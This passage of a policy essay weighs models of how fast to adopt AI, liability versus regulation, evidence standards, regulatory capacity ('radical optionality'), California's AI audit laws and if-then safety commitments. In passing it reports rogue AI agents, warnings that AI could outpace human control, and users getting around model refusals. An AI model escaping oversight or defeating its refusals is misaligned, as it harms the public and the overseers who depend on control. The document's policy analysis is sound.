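The right-hand side shrinks as confidence grows, so the sectors with the least potential for harm switch first. The rest follow, slowly at the beginning and faster later.

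In an illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology grows at 2% a year and society discounts future output by 4% a year. They also assume that half of the sectors would be stuck with the new technology after a disaster, that the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output, and that if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Under these assumptions, a technology that adds 0.6 percentage points to growth should take about 40 years to spread through the whole economy, and one that adds 1.8 points should take almost 60.

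A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, but only when its potential damage would exceed its benefits in the sectors concerned. One reason is that faster growth also makes the potential damage grow faster. The other is that when a technology keeps getting much better, most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little. Where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually.

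The 40- and 60-year figures should not guide policy on transformative AI. Acemoglu and Lensman have to assume that the new technology grows more slowly than the 4% discount rate, because otherwise the value of the future would be infinite and the options couldn't be compared. Transformative AI might bring growth of around 30% a year, which is far above that limit. The precautionary reasoning may still apply, but the model can't be used to determine how long the delay should be.

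In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage they might cause. A tax on use could correct this if it equalled the expected damage that each firm's sector would impose on others. If a sector's damage would be four times its output and its firms would bear half of it, the model's formula and starting values give an initial tax of about 71% of the sector's output when the technology grows at 2.6% a year. At 3.8% growth, the initial tax is five times output, which would effectively ban use. No regulator knows the growth rate precisely enough to choose between these taxes.

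Regulators need less information to set a single tax rate for the whole economy, but a single rate can't change the order in which sectors adopt AI. Social media companies, for example, might profit from AI that floods their sites with disinformation, so they would adopt it early even though it could do great harm to democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk sectors choose freely while the most dangerous ones must wait until a set date. They prove that some version of this policy is always better than leaving firms alone if firms in every sector bear less than the full damage they cause.

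### A model in which use reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how many sectors use the technology. They chose this for simplicity, and they argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, drops the assumption. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the rate of adoption, so if 30% of society adopts a harmful technology, there is a 30% chance of discovering the harm in that period.

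Let *b* be the benefit of full use in one period, *d* the damage if the technology is harmful, and *δ* the weight that society gives to the second period compared with the first. If society can abandon the technology later, it should adopt it fully at once when:

*probability of harm < (1 + δ)b ÷ (d + δb)*

Suppose a technology's benefit is 1, its potential damage is 5 and both periods count equally. Someone who expects to learn nothing from using it should adopt it only if the probability of harm is below 20%. Someone who learns from use should adopt it up to about 33%, accepting an expected loss in the first period to find out whether it is harmful. (Gans's January 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator of the threshold formula, but the payoffs it states give a plus.)

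If adoption is irreversible, caution is justified again. With the same numbers and a 20% probability of harm, full adoption and no adoption in the first period are both worth zero, while adoption at half scale is worth 0.2. Gans compares how much society should adopt in the first period with how much it would adopt if it could not learn at all. He uses "lab learning" to mean discovery that does not depend on adoption, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

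| How society learns | If it can reverse adoption | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, and pessimists may speed up |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down, and pessimists do not change |

In this context, an optimist would adopt the technology based on current beliefs, while a pessimist would not but may still want a small amount of use to learn more about it. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* concludes that governments should encourage small-scale experiments rather than pause AI development.

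Neither assumption about learning fits all of AI. Gans points out that pre-market tests work well for drugs and building materials but less well when the outcome depends on how people respond. A laboratory could measure whether a chatbot writes good essays, but it could hardly have shown how chatbots would affect homework. A long delay before release mostly postpones the discovery of harms like this.

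Biological weapons are a different case. Evaluators can test privately whether a model gives useful help to someone trying to make one, and nobody should wait for real use to find out. Restricting the model to a tenth of its potential users does not cut the danger to a tenth, because one malicious group may be enough to cause the full harm. If the trial in the opening example carried the full loss of 200, it would be worth −10. A sensible government would therefore let schools and offices experiment with AI while requiring laboratory tests for dangerous biological knowledge, rather than setting one pace for all AI adoption.

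Both models have a weakness that matters more for AI than for most technologies. They assume that the danger stays the same, so time without bad news counts as evidence of safety. But AI developers keep releasing systems with new abilities, and ten safe years with chatbots would be weak evidence about a system that can run a laboratory by itself. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner grows steadily more confident, whereas a real regulator might have to start gathering evidence again with each generation of AI systems.

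### The case for restraint

A bad law can also be hard to repeal, which gives governments a reason to wait before regulating. The law professor Gregory Dickinson makes this case at length in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He thinks the main danger is how governments respond to a technology, and that existing general law can handle most of what AI will do.

Dickinson first argues that legislators are unlikely to know enough to regulate AI well. The economist Friedrich Hayek observed that much of what a planner would need to know is scattered among millions of people, many of whom could not put it into words. To regulate self-driving cars well, legislators would need to understand the sensors, the software, and how much risk each community accepts in return for convenience. Dickinson notes that after about a century of study, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful,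 and he questions whether anyone can write wise laws on generative AI now.

Dickinson also expects companies to shape the rules. Large technology firms know more than the officials who regulate them and have far more at stake than any individual voter. In 2018, California's legislators rushed through a privacy law to head off a stricter ballot measure, relying partly on language from industry lobbyists. Large companies could absorb the cost of complying more easily than smaller competitors. Dickinson grants that the law also expanded users' rights.

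Officials have an incentive to be cautious. The public blames a drug regulator that approves a harmful medicine, but rarely notices the patients who die while a good one waits for approval. Rules are also hard to change once they exist. American agencies have to produce so many analyses, and expect so many lawsuits, that they increasingly avoid making or updating formal rules. Congress can be even slower. It passed an anti-hacking law in 1986 and later broadened it, but it was the Supreme Court that narrowed it, in 2021.

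Dickinson would rely on courts instead. Defamation law, for example, does not require a human author. If a chatbot falsely reports that a mayor went to prison for bribery, the developer can be liable for a defective design, or for leaving the statement up after learning it was false. When a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, the victim may be unable to show what went wrong inside the software. Courts could then make the manufacturer pay regardless of fault, or presume it was careless unless it proves otherwise. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes comparing the harm an AI causes with the average harm that people and other AI systems cause in the same task.

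The wider policy is permissionless innovation, a phrase Dickinson takes from the policy analyst Adam Thierer. Under it, anyone may build and sell a new technology without asking permission, and the law intervenes when it demonstrably causes harm.

Dickinson's argument from knowledge is strong against detailed rules, such as how a website may arrange its buttons, but much weaker against a duty to report accidents or test results, because reporting brings scattered knowledge to people who lack it. His argument from slow procedure supports both waiting and regulating early. If an agency needs five years to write a rule, a bad rule will last a long time, but an agency that waits for clear harm before starting will leave people unprotected for five more years.

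### Can courts deal with catastrophe?

Dickinson's examples include a defamed mayor, a crashed car and a deceived shopper. In each, an identifiable victim can sue a company that can afford to pay. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works less well than regulation when the harm could exceed what the defendant owns, or when the person responsible is likely to escape a lawsuit. He also argued in favor of liability that companies often understand their own risks better than regulators do.

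Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer is worth $5 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But a court can take at most the developer's $5 billion, so the developer's expected bill is only $50 million. If it could remove the risk by spending $1 billion on safety, it would have no financial reason to do so, even though this would prevent $10 billion of expected damage.

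Dickinson considers private insurance the more efficient way to cover losses for which nobody is legally at fault. This is sensible for car accidents, but no insurer could pay out $1 trillion, and a developer has little reason to insure against losses it would never have to pay. A government could require developers to carry insurance, but that would be regulation before any harm occurs, which Dickinson wants to avoid.

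Irreversible harm is a separate difficulty. Damages can compensate a driver for a broken leg or a ruined car, but they can't end an epidemic, and in the worst case no court would be left to award them. Lawsuits may also be too slow. Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, expects them to move no faster in 2030 than they do today, and by then AI may be changing much faster. Acemoglu and Lensman find a related problem with taxes charged only after a disaster. By that point firms have already stopped using the technology wherever they can, so collecting the tax would not change which technology they use, and firms may doubt in advance that the government would collect it.

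The legal scholar Gabriel Weil offered the liability side's best answer in 2024. He proposed that when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk, so that the developer pays for it while it still has money. This might help when smaller harms come before a disaster, but judges or juries would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen, which is the same forecasting problem that made Dickinson distrust legislators.

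In another economic model, Gans finds that liability and other measures taken after harm do better than advance restrictions "in many scenarios". That seems right for most AI products and services. Despite Dickinson's case for restraint, advance rules are still needed where one failure could kill a great many people or bankrupt the company responsible.

### Limiting the damage and reducing the uncertainty

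Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists whose doubts about extinction estimates Tokson tried to answer, make a different case against heavy restrictions. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI's effects to be large but to arrive over decades, because people and organisations change slowly even when the technology improves quickly. They also expect people to stay in control of AI.

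Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, which means acting before a harm occurs so that it does less damage. They use phishing as an example. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so training the model to refuse is a poor defence. Email filters and web browsers can catch the fraud later, whichever model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with non-proliferation, the policy of keeping powerful models in the hands of a few companies. They argue that non-proliferation concentrates power and leaves society exposed if one of those companies makes a mistake.

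Resilience also reduces the value of waiting. In the opening example, halving the potential loss to 100 raises the value of full use from the start to 10, more than the 9 from waiting. Gans reaches a similar result for reversible adoption when society learns from use. A government that can limit the damage has less to gain from adopting rapidly to discover harms.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself, by funding research on risks, collecting reports of accidents, and protecting both employees who reveal problems and outside researchers who test AI products. This is the most persuasive part of their programme because a government can do it all without deciding whether AI is a normal technology. Their case for resilience depends more on their forecast of gradual change. Defences against fraud or hacking can improve over years, but if AI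 transformed society in two or three, hospitals and water companies might not have time to adapt. Some attacks, probably including the release of a new pathogen, are also much easier to carry out than to defend against.

### How much evidence is enough?

Nearly everyone in this debate wants evidence, but they disagree about how much a government needs before it acts and who should have to supply it. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), by Rishi Bommasani and co-authors, argues that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that policy should in turn help produce evidence faster. The paper acknowledges that standards of proof differ between fields of policy, so there is no ready-made standard for AI.

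Bommasani, Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier helped develop a test called marginal risk, which is the danger an AI system adds beyond that of existing tools. If a model explains how to grow a bacterium, the test is whether it helps more than a search engine or a textbook would. The test is useful because many frightening demonstrations skip this comparison.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worry about requiring too much evidence before regulating. They point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for more evidence and used the delay to protect their business. They also argue that the available evidence is biased, because companies know the most about their own systems and choose what to publish, and because researchers find it easier to study harms that have already happened than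 harms without precedent. A government that insists on proof of harm would therefore neglect unprecedented risks the most.

Casper and his co-authors conclude that AI regulation should first aim to produce evidence. They list 15 goals, including registering models, having outsiders assess the risks and requiring companies to report incidents. Most of these would require developers to document their work rather than stop it. Bommasani and his co-authors also want testing before release, more disclosure from companies and legal protection for independent researchers, so the two groups agree about producing evidence much more than their papers' titles suggest.

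The two sides differ more over what a government may do before the evidence arrives. Someone who requires proof of marginal risk would wait for it before limiting what companies can build. Casper and his co-authors think that serious but unproven risks may justify acting sooner. Waiting for proof suits harms that society can reverse, such as those caused by bad homework policies. For a danger like engineered pathogens, proof might come only from a catastrophe, so governments have to rely on laboratory results and expert judgement.

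Stating the standard in advance is one way to keep it from moving. Ball opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 because he thought models could not yet reason well enough, by reflecting on their work and catching their own mistakes, to pose a serious near-term risk of catastrophe. He publicly committed to changing his mind if they gained that ability. OpenAI then released o1, its first "reasoning" model, and after a few weeks of experiments Ball decided it met his condition. A year later he supported SB 53, SB 1047's successor.

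Ball waited about a year and no catastrophe happened, but that is weak evidence that waiting was safe. Ball predicts that the politics of AI will become coarser and more populist. A reader of his essay objected that, if he is right, legislators who wait may understand the problem better but find it harder to pass a sensible law.

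## What would it mean to build the capacity to regulate before regulating?

A government that puts off heavy regulation can use the time to hire experts, collect information and learn how to test AI models. In April 2026, "Radical Optionality", an essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, researchers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), turned this idea into a strategy of the same name. Governments would avoid heavy rules for now while spending heavily on regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, information, legal powers and technical facilities they need to regulate competently. Avoiding heavy rules is a moderate position, but the strategy is radical in how much it would have governments devote to building this capacity, an "almost unlimited" amount of money, effort and political capital.

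### The case for preparing first

Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions. There is a real possibility that companies will develop transformative AI within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. A technology with so much military importance will eventually need some government oversight. And a competent regulator takes years to build, so a government that waits until transformative AI exists will start too late.

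When to start depends most on how long we assume a regulator takes to build. If a government could assemble a good one in three months, it could safely wait for clearer evidence. Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023, and by 2026 people were citing it as a world leader, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. That is quick for a public body, but a government that began in 2027 and worked as fast would be ready in 2030, after the earliest forecast dates for AI that matches the best human professionals.

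Supporters of permissionless innovation would leave AI to the market and existing law. Winter and Bullock grant that this approach has often worked. They think the American government did well to leave the early internet alone, and that overregulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from other power stations' air pollution. But almost nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes comparably important to armies, governments will regulate it, and an unprepared government is likely to do so harshly or badly. Anyone who wants no new AI law at all therefore has to be fairly confident that AI won't become that powerful, though the comparison doesn't settle how much regulation AI needs.

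Winter and Bullock oppose strict early rules, arguing that governments are bad at predicting technology. For example, Congress regulated the home taping of music in 1992, and the personal computer soon made the law mostly obsolete. They also reject arguments like Tokson's, because limits in democracies might not reduce the chance of a catastrophe. They do not object to milder forms of precaution that weigh costs against benefits.

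One obsolete law is weak evidence against early regulation in general. The point about slow institutions is stronger, because strict rules need experts too. A licensing law does little good if nobody at the agency can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, think European governments risk regulating without the expertise to enforce the rules.

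### What each measure makes possible

Each measure LawAI recommends lets a government do something later that it could not otherwise do well. The table lists the main measures and their drawbacks, including a few that Winter and Bullock do not acknowledge.

| Measure | What a government could do later | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reporting by AI companies | React to a worrying test result before the model is on sale | Staff time, and the risk that secrets leak from the agency |
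| Public transparency | Draw on outside researchers who have studied companies' safety plans | Rivals may learn something useful |
| Whistleblower protection | Learn about dangers that managers conceal | Some frivolous lawsuits and leaks of trade secrets |
| Evaluations | Judge a model without relying on its developer's word | Computing power and scarce experts |
| Security standards | Delay a dangerous model, because nobody has stolen it yet | Security spending, and slower work inside the companies |
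| Hiring | Respond to an emergency within days | High salaries for people who may turn out not to be needed |

Reporting requirements place little burden on AI developers. A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed during the Biden administration would have required developers of the most advanced models to report their safety test results and how they protected their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Winter and Bullock estimate the burden as one email every few months from each of about five companies. This estimate leaves out the work behind the email, though the largest developers already do most of that work. The companies that commented on the proposal asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

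In California, an engineer outside the safety team who reports a dangerous but legal AI model may have no whistleblower protection. SB 53, a 2025 state law on the most advanced models, protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if dealing with those risks is part of their job. Other California law protects anyone who reports a breach of the law. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws, many of them critical, and a company that released a similar model without warning would probably have broken no law. A proposed federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees who tell a government agency about "substantial and specific" dangers to the public. American railway workers already have similar protection.

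Security differs from the other measures because a failure is irreversible. Once a foreign government has copied a model's weights, delaying the public release achieves little. Winter and Bullock want the US government to write detailed voluntary standards and make them a condition of federal contracts, as the Defense Department does for cybersecurity. The standards would not be entirely voluntary for companies that want to keep their government customers, so they may cost companies more than Winter and Bullock suggest.

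Hiring is the hardest part of building this capacity. Bullock (2026) notes that Meta has offered top AI researchers ten-figure pay packages, which no ministry can match. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. They also want the EU to shorten its hiring process and resist pressure to divide jobs among member states' nationals.

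### Is almost any public spending worth it?

Winter and Bullock think that governments should hardly worry about what these measures cost in money. Even if a measure has a 95% chance of being a waste, they argue, a 5% chance of some positive effect on "the most important invention in human history" would justify the cost a thousand times over. This is an expected-value argument. Written out in full, a measure is worth adopting when:

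*p × B > C + I + q × H*

Here *p* is the chance that the measure helps and *B* is the benefit if it does. *C* is public spending, *I* is the expected cost to innovation, *q* is the chance that the measure makes things worse, and *H* is the harm if it does. Winter and Bullock set *p* at 5% and treat *I* and *q* as close to zero. The benefit must then exceed 20 times the spending to justify it. For the expected benefit to be a thousand times the spending, *B* must be 20,000 times the spending, or $20 trillion for a $1 billion programme.

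A change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution could easily be worth more than that. But *B* includes only the value that the measure itself adds. Suppose a good transition to transformative AI is worth $100 trillion more than a bad one, and that the programme, if it works, raises the chance of a good transition by one in a thousand. *B* is then $100 billion, and a 5% chance of it is worth $5 billion. The programme is worth five times its cost, which is excellent but far less than a thousand times.

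A small chance of harm can cancel the programme's expected benefit. Suppose the programme also has a 4% chance of lowering the odds of a good transition by one in a thousand, perhaps because spies steal the secrets the government has collected. The expected harm is $4 billion, and the programme only breaks even. If AI were adding $1 trillion a year to the economy and the programme delayed those gains by two days, that would cost about $5.5 billion, also more than the expected benefit.

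High stakes make public spending look small by comparison, but they also magnify the harm from a bad measure or from delay. Winter and Bullock make much the same point against the precautionary principle when they doubt that AI's risks are any "more infinite" than its benefits. High stakes are a convincing reason to spend on measures that are very unlikely to do damage, such as paying evaluators well, but they don't justify a measure that is about as likely to hurt as to help.

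The argument also doesn't help a minister choose between measures. Its test is so generous that hundreds of proposals could pass it, and good experts and political goodwill are scarce even when there is enough money. Winter and Bullock accept that most of the spending will have been wasted if AI stops improving.

### Would governments misuse the capacity?

An agency with a large staff and plenty of information may look for reasons to use them. Bullock compares this to giving the government a hammer and hoping it won't start to imagine nails, and he admits he can't promise that nobody will abuse the new powers. He and Winter answer that elected politicians should supervise the regulators, and that crippling an agency in advance is a short-sighted way to prevent overregulation. They add that most of their measures only help officials learn. That is reassuring about a testing laboratory, which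 can't order anyone to do anything, but less so about reporting duties, which an agency could gradually extend until they became a burden.

Flexibility can also weaken democratic control. An agency can update a rule faster than Congress can amend a law, but voters cannot remove its officials, and if it skips public consultation to save time, the public loses a chance to object. The US Supreme Court has recently limited how much power Congress may hand to agencies. Winter and Bullock accept the trade-off and argue that an unprepared government could do something far less democratic. They have in mind a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that the US government will ban private work on transformative AI and run its own "Manhattan Project", perhaps from 2027 or 2028. A well-informed government would have more alternatives to a takeover, although what it learns might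 also lead it to take over sooner.

A government could also use this capacity to punish its opponents, so Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list. They cite the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which they believe officials used powers meant for wartime and foreign enemies to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet in a genuine emergency a government might need to do the same things, such as forcing a company to change a dangerous model. As a partial remedy, they suggest a law that would let officials use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders.

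Funding cannot guarantee an agency's independence. A commenter on AI Frontiers, which published Bullock's article, pointed to a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that lets the president fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The commenter expects this to make an expert staff much harder to build. Winter and Bullock rely on Congress and the White House for oversight, but this offers little protection if the White House is the source of the abuse.

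### Private regulators and California's audit laws

If governments can't hire enough experts, private bodies might do some of the regulating. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed regulatory markets, in which the government licenses private regulators and AI companies choose among them. The regulators compete to find cheap and effective ways of keeping AI safe, and they can change their methods faster than a ministry can. Dean Ball has proposed a similar scheme.

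Competition for customers may also reward leniency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Both proposals rely on a well-resourced government office to recognise lax private regulators and take away their licences, so Winter and Bullock conclude that private governance cannot replace public capacity. They add that an industry group has no legal means of stopping a reckless company that ignores its standards.

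California has now adopted a much weaker version of the idea. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that early drafts of the bill came close to a regulatory market. The state's attorney general would have designated private organisations, for three years at a time, to certify AI models as safe. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators later dropped both provisions.

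Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final law on 9 September 2026. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Companies don't have to hire these auditors, but if they do, the fee can't depend on the result. If somebody sues a company over harm from an AI system, a suitable audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

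A companion law, AB 1405, will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state from 2029. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria by May 2027, eight months before the legal deadline. He also asked for advice on placing auditors inside AI companies and on a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models.

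In a letter opposing SB 813, the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, argued that California should decide which uses of AI need an audit before it starts approving auditors. Winter and Bullock would reverse that order. If legislators wait, they may decide that some models need an urgent audit and find nobody qualified to do it. The Alliance's doubts about quality are harder to dismiss. SB 813 sets no minimum experience for auditors, so an official title could give a weak auditor undeserved credibility. The Alliance also expects companies to feel pressure to buy "voluntary" audits as protection against lawsuits. That pressure makes the law less voluntary than it looks, though people who want more audits may welcome it.

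### Does the strategy suit the AI industry?

Radical optionality places few demands on AI companies. Taxpayers bear most of the cost, and binding limits come later, if at all. The Future of Life Institute's podcast interview with Bullock, *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, covers the charge that this is convenient for industry.

Some leading AI companies have asked for auditing requirements, which might seem to support the charge, but the industry is divided. OpenAI is a member of the Business Software Alliance, yet Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that it supported both California laws that the Alliance opposed. OpenAI also urged Congress to adopt mandatory safety requirements. Audits might still be useful even if a company favours them because they reassure its customers or because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for them.

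A more serious worry is that a light law could use up the political will for a stronger one, since legislators who have passed a transparency act can tell voters they have dealt with AI. Winter and Bullock advise people who want stricter rules to support their measures and keep campaigning for more. This assumes that the first success won't end the campaign, and in California it didn't. The state passed SB 53 in 2025, the audit laws followed a year later, and within days Newsom was asking about tougher measures. This is some evidence, though from only one state, that modest laws can lead to further ones.

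### How much capacity do governments have now?

Britain has invested the most in testing. Its AI Security Institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* announced a further £120 million for testing new systems and developing technical standards. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the Budget also set aside £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

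The American equivalent, first called the AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets about $10 million a year, which WSOC-TV puts at about one-eighth of the British budget, although nearly all the leading Western AI companies are American. Matching Britain would cost about $70 million more a year. That would pay for itself even with only a 5% chance of bringing a benefit of $1.4 billion, roughly the damage from one very serious cyberattack. Winter and Bullock's argument about spending is most persuasive here because it doesn't assume trillions of dollars in benefits.

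This kind of capacity let the British institute warn the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in November 2026 that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will work for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports. The institute also said that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but stressed that this was highly uncertain. Burnham cited the letter when he called for an international agreement. But the institute is a research directorate inside a ministry, according to the AI Security Institute, and not a regulator, so it cannot order a company to withdraw a model.

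The EU has stronger legal powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself under the EU's AI Act. The Commission can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. But LawAI reports that both the EU and the US are struggling to fill critical AI posts with highly qualified staff.

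American states have concentrated on disclosure. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report certain critical safety incidents, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* explains. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Winter and Bullock point out that such laws mostly make companies produce documents they were already publishing voluntarily. The EU's code of practice goes further, with a separate report on how each model complies with the company's safety framework. California requires no outside audit, so a company there can publish a safety plan without anyone independent checking that it follows it.

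### Knowing when to act

A government that has built this capacity still has to decide when to use it. Winter and Bullock think it should act when regulation clearly becomes necessary, but people who disagree about AI will also disagree about when that is. Another commenter on AI Frontiers noted that some harms never produce an obvious moment for action. If hiring software ranks an applicant 47th instead of 12th, nobody sues, though millions of such errors could do great damage.

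Building capacity would lose much of its advantage over waiting and restriction if the government were slow to use it. The earlier comparison assumed that the government acted in time, so capacity reduced the loss from rapid change from 100 points to 35. If the government acts in time in only half of cases, and otherwise suffers the full loss, the average loss is 67.5 points. Building capacity then has the highest expected value only if the chance of rapid change is between about 4% and 23%, rather than between 2% and 48%. Restriction becomes the best choice under minimax regret.

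Even officials who see the danger in time may lack the authority to act. LawAI notes that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, as part of its argument against blocking state AI laws before a federal replacement exists. Winter and Bullock have good reasons for leaving out wider emergency powers, but without those powers an American agency that discovers a dangerous model may be able to do little more than publish a warning and wait for a new law. Legislators could shorten the wait by passing conditional rules in advance, but they would first have to agree on which test results or events would trigger them.

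## How can rules be written so that they change with the evidence?

People who disagree about when, or whether, dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on what a developer should do if it does. An if-then rule turns that agreement into a duty that takes effect only when a stated condition, called the trigger, is met. People who think the danger is near can support the rule because they expect it to provide protection soon, while those who don't expect the danger at all can accept it as little more than a requirement to run tests.

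Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). At that time, AI companies made these commitments voluntarily. Karnofsky thought policymakers might be able to turn the ones that worked into regulation after about two years of trial. He did not expect voluntary commitments alone to stop companies from racing toward large profits.

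### The parts of an if-then rule

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise someone on making a chemical or biological weapon as well as a human expert could.

| Part of the rule | In the example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | How much the model helps a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise | Nobody can safely run the real experiment |
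| Threshold | A substantial chance of success, such as more than 10% | People have to agree on which weapons count as catastrophic |
| Decision-maker | The developer at first, with outside auditors and regulators later | The developer loses money if it finds that its model has crossed the threshold |
| Duty | Keep even determined users from getting the advice, and keep terrorists from stealing the model, or else neither release nor store it | Users keep finding ways around a model's refusals |
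| Time to comply | None once the ability is present, so preparation has to start earlier | Nobody knows exactly how far away the ability is |

Evaluators can only approximate the ideal experiment. They might ask volunteers to work with a harmless microbe that poses similar technical problems, or have a human expert play the part of a future model to find out which steps novices get stuck on. In most tests, though, they just ask the model questions about chemistry or biology. A model that does badly is probably far from being a useful adviser, but evaluators learn much less from a good score, because answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work.

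A developer that needs a year to secure its computers can't wait until the model is already dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment paper therefore recommends a buffer, so that the duty starts when tests suggest the ability is near. If the measured ability doubles at a steady rate, the trigger should be set at:

*trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(months needed to comply ÷ months per doubling)*

Suppose the ability doubles every four months. If the safeguards take eight months to build, the trigger has to be a quarter of the dangerous level, and if they take a year, it has to be an eighth. A lower trigger also means more false alarms.

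The formula fails if abilities jump. Kolt and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved about 2% of the problems, but OpenAI's o3 solved more than 25%. If the trigger had been 5% and the dangerous level 20%, o3 would have passed both at once.

Some researchers prefer to leave triggers vague. Kolt and colleagues compared four AI governance frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union. All four could change, but none specified what information would prompt a change. The researchers see advantages in this, because nobody can list every contingency in advance. They would let regulators act on interim test results. They argue that when a failure can spread between connected systems, the harm from delay multiplies, while the burdens of early safeguards often only add up. This is a good argument for letting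 officials act before a trigger is met, but a weaker one for having no trigger, because without one officials could ignore all the evidence.

### Expiry dates, reviews, sandboxes and agencies

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American group that generally favours light regulation, recommends sunset clauses and mandatory periodic reviews for future AI rules. If legislators are deadlocked, a sunset clause can end a law that still works. In July 2023 the American programme for protecting chemical plants from terrorists lapsed because Congress failed to renew it, although nobody had shown that the threat was gone. Legislators can also renew laws out of habit. Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date and made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

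Scheduled reviews avoid accidental expiry, but they don't require any change to the rules. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to amend its list of high-risk uses. AI can change a lot in a year, and the Commission can complete each review on time without fixing a bad list.

In what most regulators call a regulatory sandbox, a few companies try out a product under supervision while the regulator relaxes some rules. Sandboxes are good at revealing common problems, such as customers misunderstanding a banking app, but poor at revealing rare ones. If a product causes a disaster once in 10,000 uses, a trial of 1,000 uses has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. The companies are also likely to behave better than usual because the regulator is watching.

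A legislature can also let an agency define key terms and update them, which is usually faster than amending a law. Winter and Bullock recommend this for the term "frontier model", meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time. But the agency can put off the update, change the definition to suit a powerful company, or be delayed for years by lawsuits.

Reuel and Undheim (2024) argue in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* that officials should revise AI rules quickly and repeatedly as they learn what works. They acknowledge that frequent revision could leave companies unsure of their duties and make it easier for industry to capture the regulator. For example, a company planning a data centre years ahead can't rely on a rule that changes every few months.

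### How a threshold goes out of date

Misspecification is a mismatch between what a rule measures or covers and the rule's purpose. Legislators who want to regulate dangerous models can't measure danger directly, so they measure something related to it, such as the computing power used in training. That relationship may hold when they pass the law but weaken later.

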